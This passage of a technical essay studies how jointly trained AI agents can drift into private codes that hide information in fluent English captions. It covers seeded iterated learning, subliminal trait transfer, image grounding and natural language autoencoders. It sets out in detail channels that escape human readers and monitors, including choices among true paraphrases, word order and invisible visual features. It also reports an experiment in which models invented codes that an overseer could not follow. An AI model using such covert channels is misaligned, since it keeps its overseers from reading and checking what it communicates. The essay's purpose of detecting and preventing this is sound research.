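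The next cycle makes a new teacher from the updated student. In the translation game, *k*₁ was 4,000, *k*₂ was 200 and *k*₂′ was 300. The method uses no human examples after pretraining.

The game's reward trains the student's receiver but never directly trains the student's sender. The receiver can learn to use any pattern the sender has picked up. For a private code to last, the student's sender has to copy it from the teacher's messages, and the student's receiver, which played no part in creating the code, then has to learn to decode it.

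### The learning bottleneck

The method comes from research on how human languages evolve. In Simon Kirby's 2001 model, each generation learns its language from a limited number of examples produced by the previous one. Learners have to use patterns in those examples to build expressions they never heard, so regular patterns survive and exceptions tend to die out. This limit is called the learning bottleneck. Neural networks generalise less reliably than Kirby's idealised learners, so Lu and colleagues limited the number of training steps instead of the number of examples.

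Suppose the teacher labels 10,000 captions and has developed two private habits. It writes a garbled string for one French phrase, which occurs in five of the captions. It also writes "is sitting" when there is a dog and "sits" when there isn't. The student gets only five examples of the first habit, but every caption about someone sitting is an example of the second. In 200 steps, the student will probably miss the first habit and could easily learn the second. The bottleneck favors whatever a network learns easily, whether or not a person can read it.

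A short imitation phase also delays a learnable habit more than it prevents one, because each cycle starts where the last one ended. Suppose that in each cycle the teacher moves halfway from its current habits to a perfect dog code, and the student copies a fifth of that change. The student then closes a tenth of the remaining distance per cycle. After 15 cycles, or 60,000 steps of play by the teacher, the student is 79% of the way to the perfect code.

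Starting each new student from the pretrained model would prevent this accumulation, because each student could carry only as much of a code as it learned in one imitation phase. Lu and colleagues tried this, but the task score quickly stopped improving, so they kept the updated student.

The theory that Lu and colleagues cite is only partly reassuring. For ideal Bayesian learners, ordinary iterated learning ends in a language that depends on the learners' biases rather than on the starting language. Another analysis found that the language probably stays close to the original if each student stays close to its teacher and the number of examples grows logarithmically with the number of cycles. But a student that stays close to its teacher will also tend to keep any code the teacher has. Lu and colleagues add that neural networks may not behave like the ideal learners in these proofs.

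### What greedy labels remove and what they sharpen

In the Lewis game, with 1,000 steps of play and 400 of imitation per cycle, seeded iterated learning had higher task and language scores on held-out objects than both unanchored training and supervised self-play. A moderate number of play steps, *k*₁, worked best. With too few, imitation interrupted the agents' progress too often, and with too many, the teacher had already drifted before imitation began.

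A very large *k*₂ did no harm, which was less expected. If the bottleneck came only from the small number of imitation steps, more steps should have let the student copy the teacher's drift. When Lu and colleagues had the student match the teacher's full probabilities for every word instead of its top choices, the language score fell as *k*₂ grew.

This is likely because drift starts before the sender's most probable word changes. In one example from the Lewis game, the sender first gave the correct word the highest probability, and a wrong word slowly overtook it. Until it did, greedy labels would still have contained the correct word, while the full probabilities already showed the shift.

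This protection depends on one word being clearly more likely than the alternatives, which isn't the case when two captions are equally good. Suppose half of the pictures have dogs, and the teacher writes "is sitting" for 51% of the pictures with a dog and 49% of those without, and "sits" for the rest. Its wording carries 0.0003 bits about whether there is a dog. But its greedy labels always use the more likely wording, which is "is sitting" for every picture with a dog and "sits" for every picture without one, so they carry a full bit.

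Greedy decoding can also erase a code. If the teacher prefers "is sitting" for 90% of pictures with a dog and 60% of those without, its wording carries 0.09 bits about the dog. But greedy decoding puts "is sitting" in every label, so the labels carry none. The code survives only if the teacher's preference crosses 50% between the two kinds of picture, which the method doesn't control.

Greedy labels also make the KL ceiling less informative. A student that copies them closely becomes almost deterministic, and a deterministic sender has a high KL even if it hides nothing. In the two-caption example, a sender that always writes "sits" has a KL of one bit and a payload of zero.

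### Evidence from the translation game

To check whether imitation made the English more regular, Lu and colleagues scored the teacher's and student's messages with a language model. In most cycles, the student's messages were more likely under the model than the teacher's. This is consistent with the bottleneck explanation, but a student that copied only part of the teacher's change would also end up closer to ordinary English than the teacher, because it started closer.

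They also stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with unanchored training. Each time, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising, so the cycle had been holding drift back without removing the agents' incentive to drift.

Some drift remained even while the cycle was running, mainly where the sender encountered rare words. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, one trained sender wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". For a man cooking burgers on a black grill, it wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". The shared fragment "datad" may be a regular stand-in for words the sender hadn't learned, and a regular habit like that would survive a bottleneck. Two examples aren't enough to establish this, and a reader would notice the habit immediately.

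### Better German from equally good English

The main result looks like a complete success. The averages below are over five runs, except for the pretrained agents.

| Training on the game | German BLEU | English BLEU | Correct image found (%) | Negative log-likelihood of the English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained agents) | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9 | 2.49 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 21.9 | 2.49 |
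| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7 | 2.15 |

Seeded iterated learning scored 6.27 German BLEU points higher than freezing the sender, without lowering English BLEU. The image model did about as well as it did with a frozen sender, and the English had a lower negative log-likelihood under the language model, meaning it was more typical text. As with supervised self-play, the messages changed in some way that helped the receiver while English BLEU stayed level.

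The sender may have become better at translating captions without using a hidden channel. It had learned from TED talks, so practice on captions could have improved its choice of words while making its grammar slightly worse, leaving BLEU unchanged. More regular English would also be easier for the receiver to translate. Human judgements slightly favour this explanation. People who could see the French preferred the new messages to the pretrained sender's in 60% of comparisons, while people who saw only the English preferred the pretrained sender's in 59%. Both differences could be due to chance.

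Alternatively, the sender's wording may have given the receiver information that the English didn't express. The agents have a reason to do this because French and German both mark distinctions that English leaves out. For example, French has "ami" for a male friend and "amie" for a female one, and German has "Freund" and "Freundin", but English has only "friend". In an invented case, a sender could write "a friend is sitting" for a woman and "a friend sits" for a man. The translation reward would favor this code because the receiver would choose the right German noun more often, but a person reading the English wouldn't learn the friend's sex.

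One comparison fits the second explanation better. Supervised self-play with α = 1 had a lower German BLEU score than seeded iterated learning (27.35 against 28.29), but the image model found the right picture from its messages more often (23.7% against 21.7%). Seeded iterated learning therefore produced messages that were more useful to its own receiver and less useful to an outside model. This is weak evidence, because identifying a picture takes different information than translating into German, so better wording could raise BLEU without helping the image model.

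Testing the messages on an equally capable outside receiver could distinguish between the explanations. Supervised self-play also lacked this test. The outside receiver would learn from human English captions and their German translations, then translate the pretrained sender's messages and the new ones. If its German score rose from, say, 21 on the pretrained sender's messages to 27 on the new ones, the improvement would be in the messages' ordinary English. If it rose only to 22, about five of the joint receiver's six extra points would depend on something the joint receiver had learned from the sender.

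That remainder could still arise without a hidden channel, since the joint receiver may just have learned to correct the sender's usual mistakes. To check, the tester could have someone paraphrase the fluent messages without seeing the French, which would keep the overt content but replace the incidental wording. If paraphrasing lowered the joint receiver's score much more than the outside receiver's, the original wording was probably carrying hidden information. Lu and colleagues ran neither test, so their scores fit both explanations.

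### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Later work on language models gives reason to doubt that imitation removes hidden habits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. They call this subliminal learning.

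*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal, and the teacher then continues short sequences of numbers. The experimenters discard any answer that isn't just numbers in the requested format. They train a student from the same base model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and then ask it questions about its favorite animal.

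Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Before training, the model named the cat as its favorite animal in 3.1% of answers. This rose to 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that favored cats, but was 2.9% after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Let *d* be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how each output changes with each weight. While the models are close, their outputs differ by about *Jd*. If the student trains on the squared difference, one gradient step of size η changes its weights by about η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. Taking the dot product with *d* shows how far this step moves the student in the teacher's direction:

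*d* · (η*J*ᵀ*Jd*) = η|*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs the experimenter uses. This result is a local approximation, and it assumes that the student sees the teacher's exact outputs instead of sampled words. Because the same weights also control other behaviour, training on numbers can change what the student says about animals.

Starting weights can matter a lot in small networks. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* also tested students that never saw an image of a handwritten digit. They learned only to match a digit classifier's extra outputs, with both networks receiving random noise as input. Students that shared the classifier's starting weights then recognised 75.16% of digits, compared with 9.52%, about the rate of guessing, for students with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) recounts an earlier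 version of the experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which three extra outputs were enough for more than 50% accuracy.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that language models also need a shared start. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small Pythia models and found that a shared start helps a great deal but isn't strictly necessary. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

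### Which traits get through

An animal preference is much simpler than a private code. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to such a code. They trained a teacher to compute an arbitrary function of four numbers, defined by a small random neural network. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed anything containing digits or words related to the task.

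A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words or word pieces explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student that learned only from the words the teacher had written explained none of it, although it learned to answer in the right format. This agrees with the Lewis game, where copying full probabilities passed on more drift than copying top choices.

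A teacher's written output can pass on a conditional rule if there is enough of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained another teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. Students that trained on its probabilities over 90,000 number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and never on prompts without one. A student that trained only on the teacher's written numbers reached 17.0% at best, and it needed about 3.4 million examples before it first answered a prompt with a female name in French.

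Greedy decoding, where the teacher always writes its most likely next token, doesn't reliably block simpler traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference for cats passed to the student most strongly under greedy decoding, though a preference for eagles passed better when the teacher's output was more random.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which adds a small trainable adapter to a frozen model, and found that the effect weakened when the adapter was very small or very large and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues traced part of this result to using one learning rate for every adapter size. When they tuned the rate for each size, the preference transferred most strongly with the smallest adapters. With 25,800 number sequences, the student named the cat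 in 87% of answers after training with the smallest adapter and 3% after training all of its weights. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

Feng and colleagues found that smaller adapters, penalties on weight changes and more unique examples all strengthened the transfer of simple preferences to the student. They suggest that these restrictions favor simple solutions, and that a hidden preference is one. A learning bottleneck is also meant to favor simple patterns, so it could preserve a simple hidden habit while removing complicated ones.

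But the evidence on another restriction, a small number of training steps, is more favorable to seeded iterated learning. When Feng and colleagues had students repeat the same 10,000 examples, the preference kept growing over 40 passes, so stopping early would have reduced it. Still, their smallest adapters learned the preference from three passes, or about 450 steps. This is the same order of magnitude as the 200 imitation steps in each cycle of the translation game, although the models and learning rates were very different.

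### How far this applies to seeded iterated learning

In seeded iterated learning, the teacher is a copy of the student trained for 4,000 more steps, so the two are much more similar than models that share only a base. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, the transferred preference also weakened or disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. The model preferred wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same prompt, 12.9% with no prompt, and 8.9% before training. Seeded iterated learning trains and uses the sender in the same game, so a change of context is unlikely to protect it from such transfer.

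The student also has an easier task than in subliminal learning. Its labels are the teacher's captions, so if the teacher hides information in them, the student can learn the code by ordinary imitation. Through subliminal learning, the student might also pick up habits that the labels don't show, so checking the labels for strange English might miss part of what it inherits.

However, these experiments involve no receiver and no game reward, so they show that a trait can pass from one model to another, but not that a sender will invent a code or that a receiver will learn to use it. Lu and colleagues also used small recurrent networks and trained all of their weights, which is the setting where subliminal transfer needed the most data. The finding is good reason not to assume that imitation removes hidden information from the messages, but it gives little indication of how many bits would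 remain.

It also suggests having a separate model paraphrase the teacher's captions before the student learns from them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that paraphrasing the training data or shuffling the numbers in it destroys the hidden signal. Tang and colleagues found that this isn't always so for number sequences. In Pythia models, random sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. If the paraphrasing model chose between "is sitting" and "sits" without regard to the original wording, it would erase the dog code. But it would also erase any useful precision in the wording, and a code in the choice of topic could survive.

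### Adding human examples to the teacher's training

In their second paper, Lu and colleagues found a weakness in seeded iterated learning that the usual scores had not shown. A sender trained this way assigned much less probability to human English translations of the captions than a sender trained with supervised self-play did.

This is the same quantity as L_human, measured on the game's own captions. A sender that always follows the dog code would score badly, but so would one that always writes "sits" and hides nothing. Training on greedy labels encourages both kinds of certainty, so the low probabilities are a warning sign but not evidence of a payload.

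Supervised seeded iterated learning combines seeded iterated learning with supervised self-play. The teacher trains on the game and human translations together, using the loss from supervised self-play, and the student then imitates the teacher. Averaged over five runs, the combination scored about the same as either method alone on German and highest on English. It avoided the late collapse of supervised self-play, and the game and the human examples no longer pushed the sender's weights in opposite directions late in training. It gave human translations more probability than seeded iterated learning did, but less than supervised self-play did.

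Lu and colleagues tried mixing human translations into the student's training data instead. This was unstable and sensitive to the proportions, and even the best mixture did worse than training the teacher on the human examples. They suggest that mixing two kinds of language disrupts the imitation step.

Like supervised self-play, the combined method takes its human translations from TED talks, so the teacher could use a code only in captions and the student would learn it from the labels. The combination fixes the collapse and part of the mismatch with human wording. It does not answer the question about the extra German, because Lu and colleagues again scored the English without giving it to an outside receiver.

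## Tying messages to images

The other anchors compare the sender's English with other English, whereas visual grounding compares it with the scene. In the translation game, every French caption describes a photograph that neither agent sees. Lee and colleagues used these photographs to reward the sender for messages that a separate network could match to the right picture. The network is VSE++, an image-caption ranker, which turns a picture and a sentence into vectors and scores how well they fit. It learned from human captions in the Flickr30k collection before the game began. The sender's reward for a message *m* is then

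log *p*_B(German | *m*) + β_G log *p*_G(image | *m*)

The first term is the receiver's log-probability for the human German translation, as before. In the second, *p*_G is the ranker's probability for the right photograph given the English message, and β_G sets the term's weight. A sender that writes "punk" for a child should therefore lose reward even if the receiver translates the message correctly.

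### What grounding recovered

Lee and colleagues tried the grounding reward alone and together with each of their language-model rewards.

| Language model in the reward | English BLEU, no grounding | English BLEU, grounding | German BLEU, no grounding | German BLEU, grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 | 14.20 | 24.51 | 26.23 |
| WikiText103 | 21.63 | 23.65 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
| MS COCO | 25.05 | 26.24 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
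| Flickr30k | 24.85 | 25.99 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

Grounding alone left the English about 13 points below the pretrained sender's 27.18. This is unsurprising, because "man black jacket table" is poor English but a good clue to a photograph. With a language model handling the grammar, grounding added between 1.1 and 2.0 points of English. Each figure averages only three runs, whose standard deviation was as high as 1.91, so no single row is convincing, but all five point the same way. (The significance test that Lee and colleagues report compares sentences from one run of each kind, so it doesn't cover variation between runs.)

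The gains were largest for words that describe things. On the TED talks, the grounded sender reproduced 33% of the adjectives in human translations, up from 21% without grounding, and 26% of the verbs, up from 18%. For determiners such as "the", the rate rose only from 72% to 74%. In the football example, the sender with only a likelihood reward had left out the sport. The grounded sender wrote "a football player in white and red talking to a coach", so a person reading the English would learn what the German translation says.

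Lee and colleagues saw no reassigned words like "punk" in the output of senders trained with both rewards. They give no systematic count, so they could have missed rarer substitutions. But the result fits the design, because grounding restricts what words can mean, at least when the ranker can connect them to something visible.

Tying messages to images can also reduce the incentive to hide information. A sender that might have hidden a friend's sex in its choice between "is sitting" and "sits" now earns an extra reward for writing "a woman" openly, because this helps the ranker find the picture, and the receiver then has less use for a code.

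Even so, the scores raise the same doubt as those for the previous two anchors. With grounding and the MS COCO language model, the English scored about one BLEU point lower than the frozen sender's, but the German scored 5.49 points higher (27.86 against 22.37). Lee and colleagues didn't test these messages on an outside receiver either, so it's unclear what improved the German.

The formula for the combined reward shows why a convention could survive. Suppose the language-model and grounding rewards have equal weights. By Bayes' rule,

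log *p*(*m*) + log *p*(image | *m*) = log *p*(*m* | image) + log *p*(image)

The last term doesn't depend on the message, so the two rewards together favor whichever caption is likeliest for the picture. The combination therefore keeps the weakness of the likelihood reward alone, which is that signalling through equally likely captions costs the sender nothing. (With separately tuned weights and an entropy bonus, the reward that Lee and colleagues used only approximates this case.)

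The sender can still choose which true things to mention and how to word them. If it sees the picture itself, it can also base those choices on features that no person would notice.

### Choosing among true descriptions

In Lee and colleagues' example, a sender has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion", and the well-anchored message is "a pair of elephants and a large feline". The message is fluent and true, but a human reader can't tell whether the feline is a lion or a tiger. If the sender writes "a large feline" for lions and "a big cat" for tigers, the receiver can learn the difference, and the choice of phrase carries one bit if the two animals are equally common. Both phrases fit both animals, so a ranker is unlikely to score one much higher than the other.

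The choice of what to mention can carry more. Suppose ten separate statements are true of a picture and a caption has room for three. There are 120 possible selections, so choosing freely among them could carry log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits. The grounding reward would discourage selections that fit many other pictures equally well. But if 16 selections identified the picture about equally well, the choice among them could still carry four bits.

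As with a likelihood reward, signalling through the choice of caption lowers the reward only slightly when the ranker scores the captions similarly. If the ranker gives the right picture a probability of 0.60 with one caption and 0.57 with another, using the weaker caption lowers the reward by β_G ln(0.60/0.57), or about 0.05β_G.

A more accurate ranker wouldn't remove this freedom, because it would still accept every true and specific description. For example, it would accept "Mike has a hat", since a person wrote that caption for the target picture.

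### Word order and function words

A ranker can often find the right picture from the nouns alone. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) measured how much each word contributed to a recurrent network that links captions to images. In the part of the network trained on images, nouns mattered most, followed by adjectives and then verbs. Function words such as "the" and "of" mattered very little. The part trained on text responded to most kinds of word. A network trained on images can largely ignore details like the auxiliary and verb ending that distinguish "is sitting" from "sits".

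VSE++, the ranker that Lee and colleagues used, has a related weakness. In *Learning Visually-Grounded Semantics from Contrastive Adversarial Samples*, Shi, Mao and colleagues (2018) tested it on 1,000 photographs with five human captions each. It ranked a correct caption first among all 5,000 for 55.7% of the photographs. The rate fell to 35.6% when they added 300 altered versions of each photograph's captions, with changed nouns, numbers or relations. With altered relations alone, it was 42.3%. Some of those captions rearranged the original words, such as "a cat feeding a person with a banana", but others changed a preposition, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of word order.

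Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether image-text models use word order. They gave the models a picture, its caption and four rearrangements of the caption's words. CLIP, a widely used model, picked the original caption 59.5% of the time on Flickr30k and 46.0% on MS COCO, where guessing would give 20%. Another model, BLIP, picked it 36.9% and 32.1% of the time. The researchers also shuffled all the words in every Flickr30k caption and had the models search for the matching photographs. CLIP's success rate fell from 59.1% to 42.3% and BLIP's from 86.9% to 77.0%. Word order therefore helped, but both models kept most of their success rate without it.

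They think the cause is the training objective, which rewards a model for matching captions to pictures in a large collection. A model rarely has to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so it can succeed by recognising horses and grass.

But these models are sensitive to sentence order. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) swapped the first two sentences of long captions, and retrieval got worse for all four models tested. The swapped captions were just as true as the originals, so a grounding reward from such a model would somewhat penalize signalling through sentence order.

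A receiver may be able to read information in a message that the ranker does not use. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP could choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle". On three synthetic datasets, CLIP chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time, close to chance. Yet simple classifiers given only CLIP's text representation could tell which attribute went with which object at least 99% of the time. The text representation contained the information, but the comparison with the image hardly used it. A receiver trained with the sender could learn to extract it, as these classifiers did.

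Newer scorers have largely fixed the failure on scrambled captions. In tests reported in *Flow-CLIP* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the original CLIP scored 58.9% and 47.6% on two caption-order tasks, while most scorers with further training reached about 80% to 97%. On two tests of spatial relations, most remained near 50%, about what guessing would score. One scorer trained specifically on spatial arrangements reached 72% and 68% on these, but it did poorly on caption order.

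Part of the improvement on caption order has little to do with images. Wei and colleagues replaced each picture with an unrelated one and checked whether the scorers still preferred the original caption. On Flickr30k, one tuned scorer preferred it 47.3% of the time, down from 82.9% with the correct picture but still far above the 20% expected from guessing. It was beating chance by recognising normal English, as a language model does.

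If an image shows a child sitting on a rock, a scorer that is sensitive to word order would stop a sender from using "a rock is sitting on a child" as a private signal. It should still accept "on a rock, a child is sitting", because that is true of the image. Progress on these benchmarks therefore rules out false word orders, but a sender could still signal through its choice among true paraphrases.

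### Features that no person would name

In the translation game, the sender sees only the French sentence, so it can't pass on anything about the photograph that isn't in the sentence. A sender that sees the photograph has much more information to build a code from. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) showed that this information can be very different from anything a person would describe.

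They rebuilt Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni's one-symbol game with photographs of 463 kinds of object and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so a sender looking at one beaver had to help the receiver find another. This was supposed to make the agents communicate about beavers rather than details of a particular photograph.

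Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested trained agents on random noise in place of photographs. Guessing would succeed half of the time.

| Training game | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Noise contains no objects, so the agents must have been using something other than the kind of object. For more than 99% of noise pairs, the sender's most likely symbol changed when the experimenters switched which input was the target. This suggests that the symbols marked a difference between the two inputs rather than naming anything in either.

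The agents' internal representations show a similar pattern. On a measure where 1 means complete agreement about which images are alike, the representations of agents that succeeded with the same photographs scored 0.98 against each other but only 0.33 against the agents' original visual input. Two photographs of avocados that were similar in the original input became dissimilar in the sender's representations, while a cabin in a field and a telephone became almost identical.

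These agents had no anchor and never used English, and the success rates come from the best of 100 training runs for each game. Only 19 of the 100 runs with different photographs succeeded. The study therefore can't show that a grounded sender would develop such a code, but it does show that joint training can make agents agree on visual features that people don't use. A grounded English-speaking sender could use the same kind of feature to choose between true captions, for example by writing "is sitting" whenever some measure of texture is higher in the target.

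Changing what the agents see can make some of these features less useful. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), giving the agents different viewpoints discouraged them from communicating about absolute position, and they settled on eight messages that mainly described colour. But the noise results show that varying the photographs isn't enough by itself.

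The grounding reward could even strengthen a code of this kind. A ranker may have learned from human captions a link between a certain wording and a certain visual feature that no person is aware of. The sender would then be rewarded for using that wording more consistently, because it would help the ranker find the right picture.

### An overseer that reads the messages as ordinary language

Modern vision-language models, which take both images and text, start with a good command of English. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had such models play an image game while another model, the overseer, tried to follow. They used GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B, Pixtral-12B and Llama 4 Maverick without further training.

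In each round, the sender and receiver saw the same ten images in different orders, and the sender described one of them. The experimenters instructed the sender to invent a language that the receiver could use but an uninformed observer couldn't. In one condition, the receiver got the sender's list of words and rules. In the other, the receiver had to invent its own language from the same ten images and use it to interpret the message. The overseer saw the images and the message but treated the message as ordinary language.

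The images were flags, everyday photographs from MS COCO, or computer-generated scenes of simple shapes from CLEVR. The table gives the accuracies when the sender, receiver and overseer were all the same model. Each accuracy comes from 300 rounds and has a standard error of at most about three points. Guessing would give 10%.

| Model | Images | Receiver with the sender's language | Receiver with its own language | Overseer |
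|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Flags | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Photographs | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | Shapes | 85% | 56% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | Flags | 72% | 59% | 26% |
| Qwen2-VL | Photographs | 44% | 42% | 15% |
| Qwen2-VL | Shapes | 45% | 38% | 21% |
| Pixtral | Flags | 80% | 62% | 22% |
| Pixtral | Photographs | 72% | 71% | 12% |
| Pixtral | Shapes | 47% | 42% | 12% |

The overseer is close to the comparable reader that Anwar and colleagues call for, because it has the receiver's abilities but not the code. With GPT-4o and photographs, the receiver scored 87 points above guessing when given the message, and the overseer scored 38 above. The 49-point gap is a little over half of the receiver's gain. With shapes, the gap was 60 points, or four fifths of the receiver's gain.

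When GPT-4o was the sender, a GPT-4o receiver without the sender's language still picked the right photograph 60% of the time, while Qwen2-VL and Pixtral each did so only 15% of the time. Carmeli and colleagues conclude that similar models can partly work out each other's languages. An overseer of the same kind as the sender might therefore do better if it knew to expect a code.

Fifteen people also tried to identify invented flags from GPT-4o's messages. With ordinary descriptions of up to five words, people were right 85% of the time and GPT-4o 97%. When the messages were covert and the guesser didn't have the sender's language, people were right 31% of the time and GPT-4o 53%. The gap between people and the model grew from 12 percentage points to 22, so GPT-4o's general skill at the game probably explains some of the larger gap but not all.

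The study is weaker evidence about anchored messages. The models hid information because the experimenters told them to, with no reward or joint training that might have led them to do so unprompted. Nothing anchored the messages to English either, and many were obviously in code. GPT-4o described one flag as "Plo Rond Cen", and on average 68% of the words in its covert messages were new. A language-model reward would penalise such strings heavily, and a ranker trained on ordinary captions would probably not match them to the right image. Carmeli and colleagues also note that they used at most ten images per game, messages based on English and overseers of the same kind as the receiver. The experiment shows that these models can create and use a code for images when asked, but not that they can hide one in fluent, accurate captions.

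### Messages that no picture can check

Grounding also depends on having an image to compare with the message. Shi and colleagues note that images usually reflect concrete concepts better than abstract ones, so they altered only sufficiently concrete nouns in their tests. A ranker can tell a dog from a cat, but an image gives it little evidence for judging a message like "I'll accept your offer if you deliver by Friday". Negotiating agents could change what "Friday" means, or signal by choosing between two wordings of the same promise, and comparing their messages with images would not reveal it.

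This is the same coverage problem that human-written examples have, but more data can't fully solve it here because much of what agents need to communicate doesn't correspond to anything visible.

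## Natural language autoencoders as a current test

Descriptions of a language model's internal state also can't be checked against a picture. When a model processes a text, each layer turns each token into an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that later layers use to predict the next token. People can't read these numbers. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trained one language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the system as a tool for auditing models. The system is also a sender-receiver game with far larger agents than the recurrent networks of 2019 and 2020. Several groups have since tested what its messages contain.

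### How the system works

The sender, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the activation verbalizer, starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and a request for an explanation. The activation replaces that token's usual vector, and the verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The receiver, or activation reconstructor, is a copy of the same model cut off at the layer the activation came from. It gets only the text and outputs a vector.

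Let *h* be the activation, *z* the text and AR(*z*) the reconstruction. Joint training minimises the average of

‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the average reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect.

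This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the developers used two anchors. The first was a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of text snippets, listing the features a language model would need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which joint training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. The second anchor was a KL penalty during joint training, which kept the verbalizer's word probabilities close to those it had after the warm start.

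In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. The reward alone therefore allowed the same kind of drift in large language models as in small translation networks.

### The same game with a harder task

The activation corresponds to the French sentence or the target picture, and success is measured by closeness to the original vector instead of the quality of the German or the choice of image. The warm start corresponds to pretraining on human examples, although here a model wrote the examples. The scale is very different, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Claude Opus 4.6 and released versions for open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

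The incentive to hide information is also stronger than in the picture game, where the receiver needs only one bit and more information doesn't increase the reward. A reconstructor has to recover thousands of numbers and still misses 20% to 40% of their variance, so almost any extra information in the text can increase the reward.

The KL penalty doesn't cap that information, because the reference model receives the same activation as the trained verbalizer and so has the payload in its input. A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a penalty coefficient of 0.01 for its smaller system, but the coefficient alone doesn't show how far training moved the verbalizer from the reference model.

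Nobody can measure the listener gap directly here, since a person can't read a description and write out thousands of numbers. Testers instead change the text and see how much the reconstruction suffers, or check what an outside reader can learn from it. They are looking for three different failures, any of which can occur alongside a high reconstruction score:

| Failure | Invented description of a conversation about trademark law | Effect on the reader |
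|---|---|---|
| Private code | An accurate account whose phrasing also tells the reconstructor that the conversation resembles a test | Misses part of the message |
| True but uninformative text | "A text about a legal matter", or a quotation of the last sentence | Learns almost nothing new |
| Fluent false text | A convincing account of a copyright dispute | Learns something wrong |

### Looking for a private code

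Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, then gave the new versions to the reconstructor. If the pair had hidden much information in the exact wording or order, the reconstructions should have become much worse. These changes caused only small drops in the variance explained, and the drops didn't grow with more training. The developers found little evidence of steganography in their systems, though they think enough training would probably produce it eventually.

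Two other rewrites did lower the score substantially, and the loss may have grown late in training. One shortened the description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The developers point out that both rewrites remove information, so some loss was expected. This fully explains the result for short summaries. The coherence result is harder to explain, because it suggests that the reconstructor was using statements that a person couldn't all accept at once. These statements need not be a code, since two conflicting guesses can be an ordinary way to express uncertainty.

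*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar, quantitative test on 60 conversations, using a released system for the model Qwen2.5-7B. A language model that was not part of the joint training reworded each description while keeping its claims. Denamganaï measured how far the reconstruction moved, as a share of the distance to the reconstruction from a different conversation's description. The median was 2.1%. This result counts against Denamganaï's hypothesis that rewording would cause substantial damage because agents trained together adopt arbitrary conventions.

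Shuffling all the words in a description moved the reconstruction by 15.2%. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that any shared convention concerns word order. But shuffling also destroys ordinary grammar, so it would degrade the reconstruction even if the description used no such convention.

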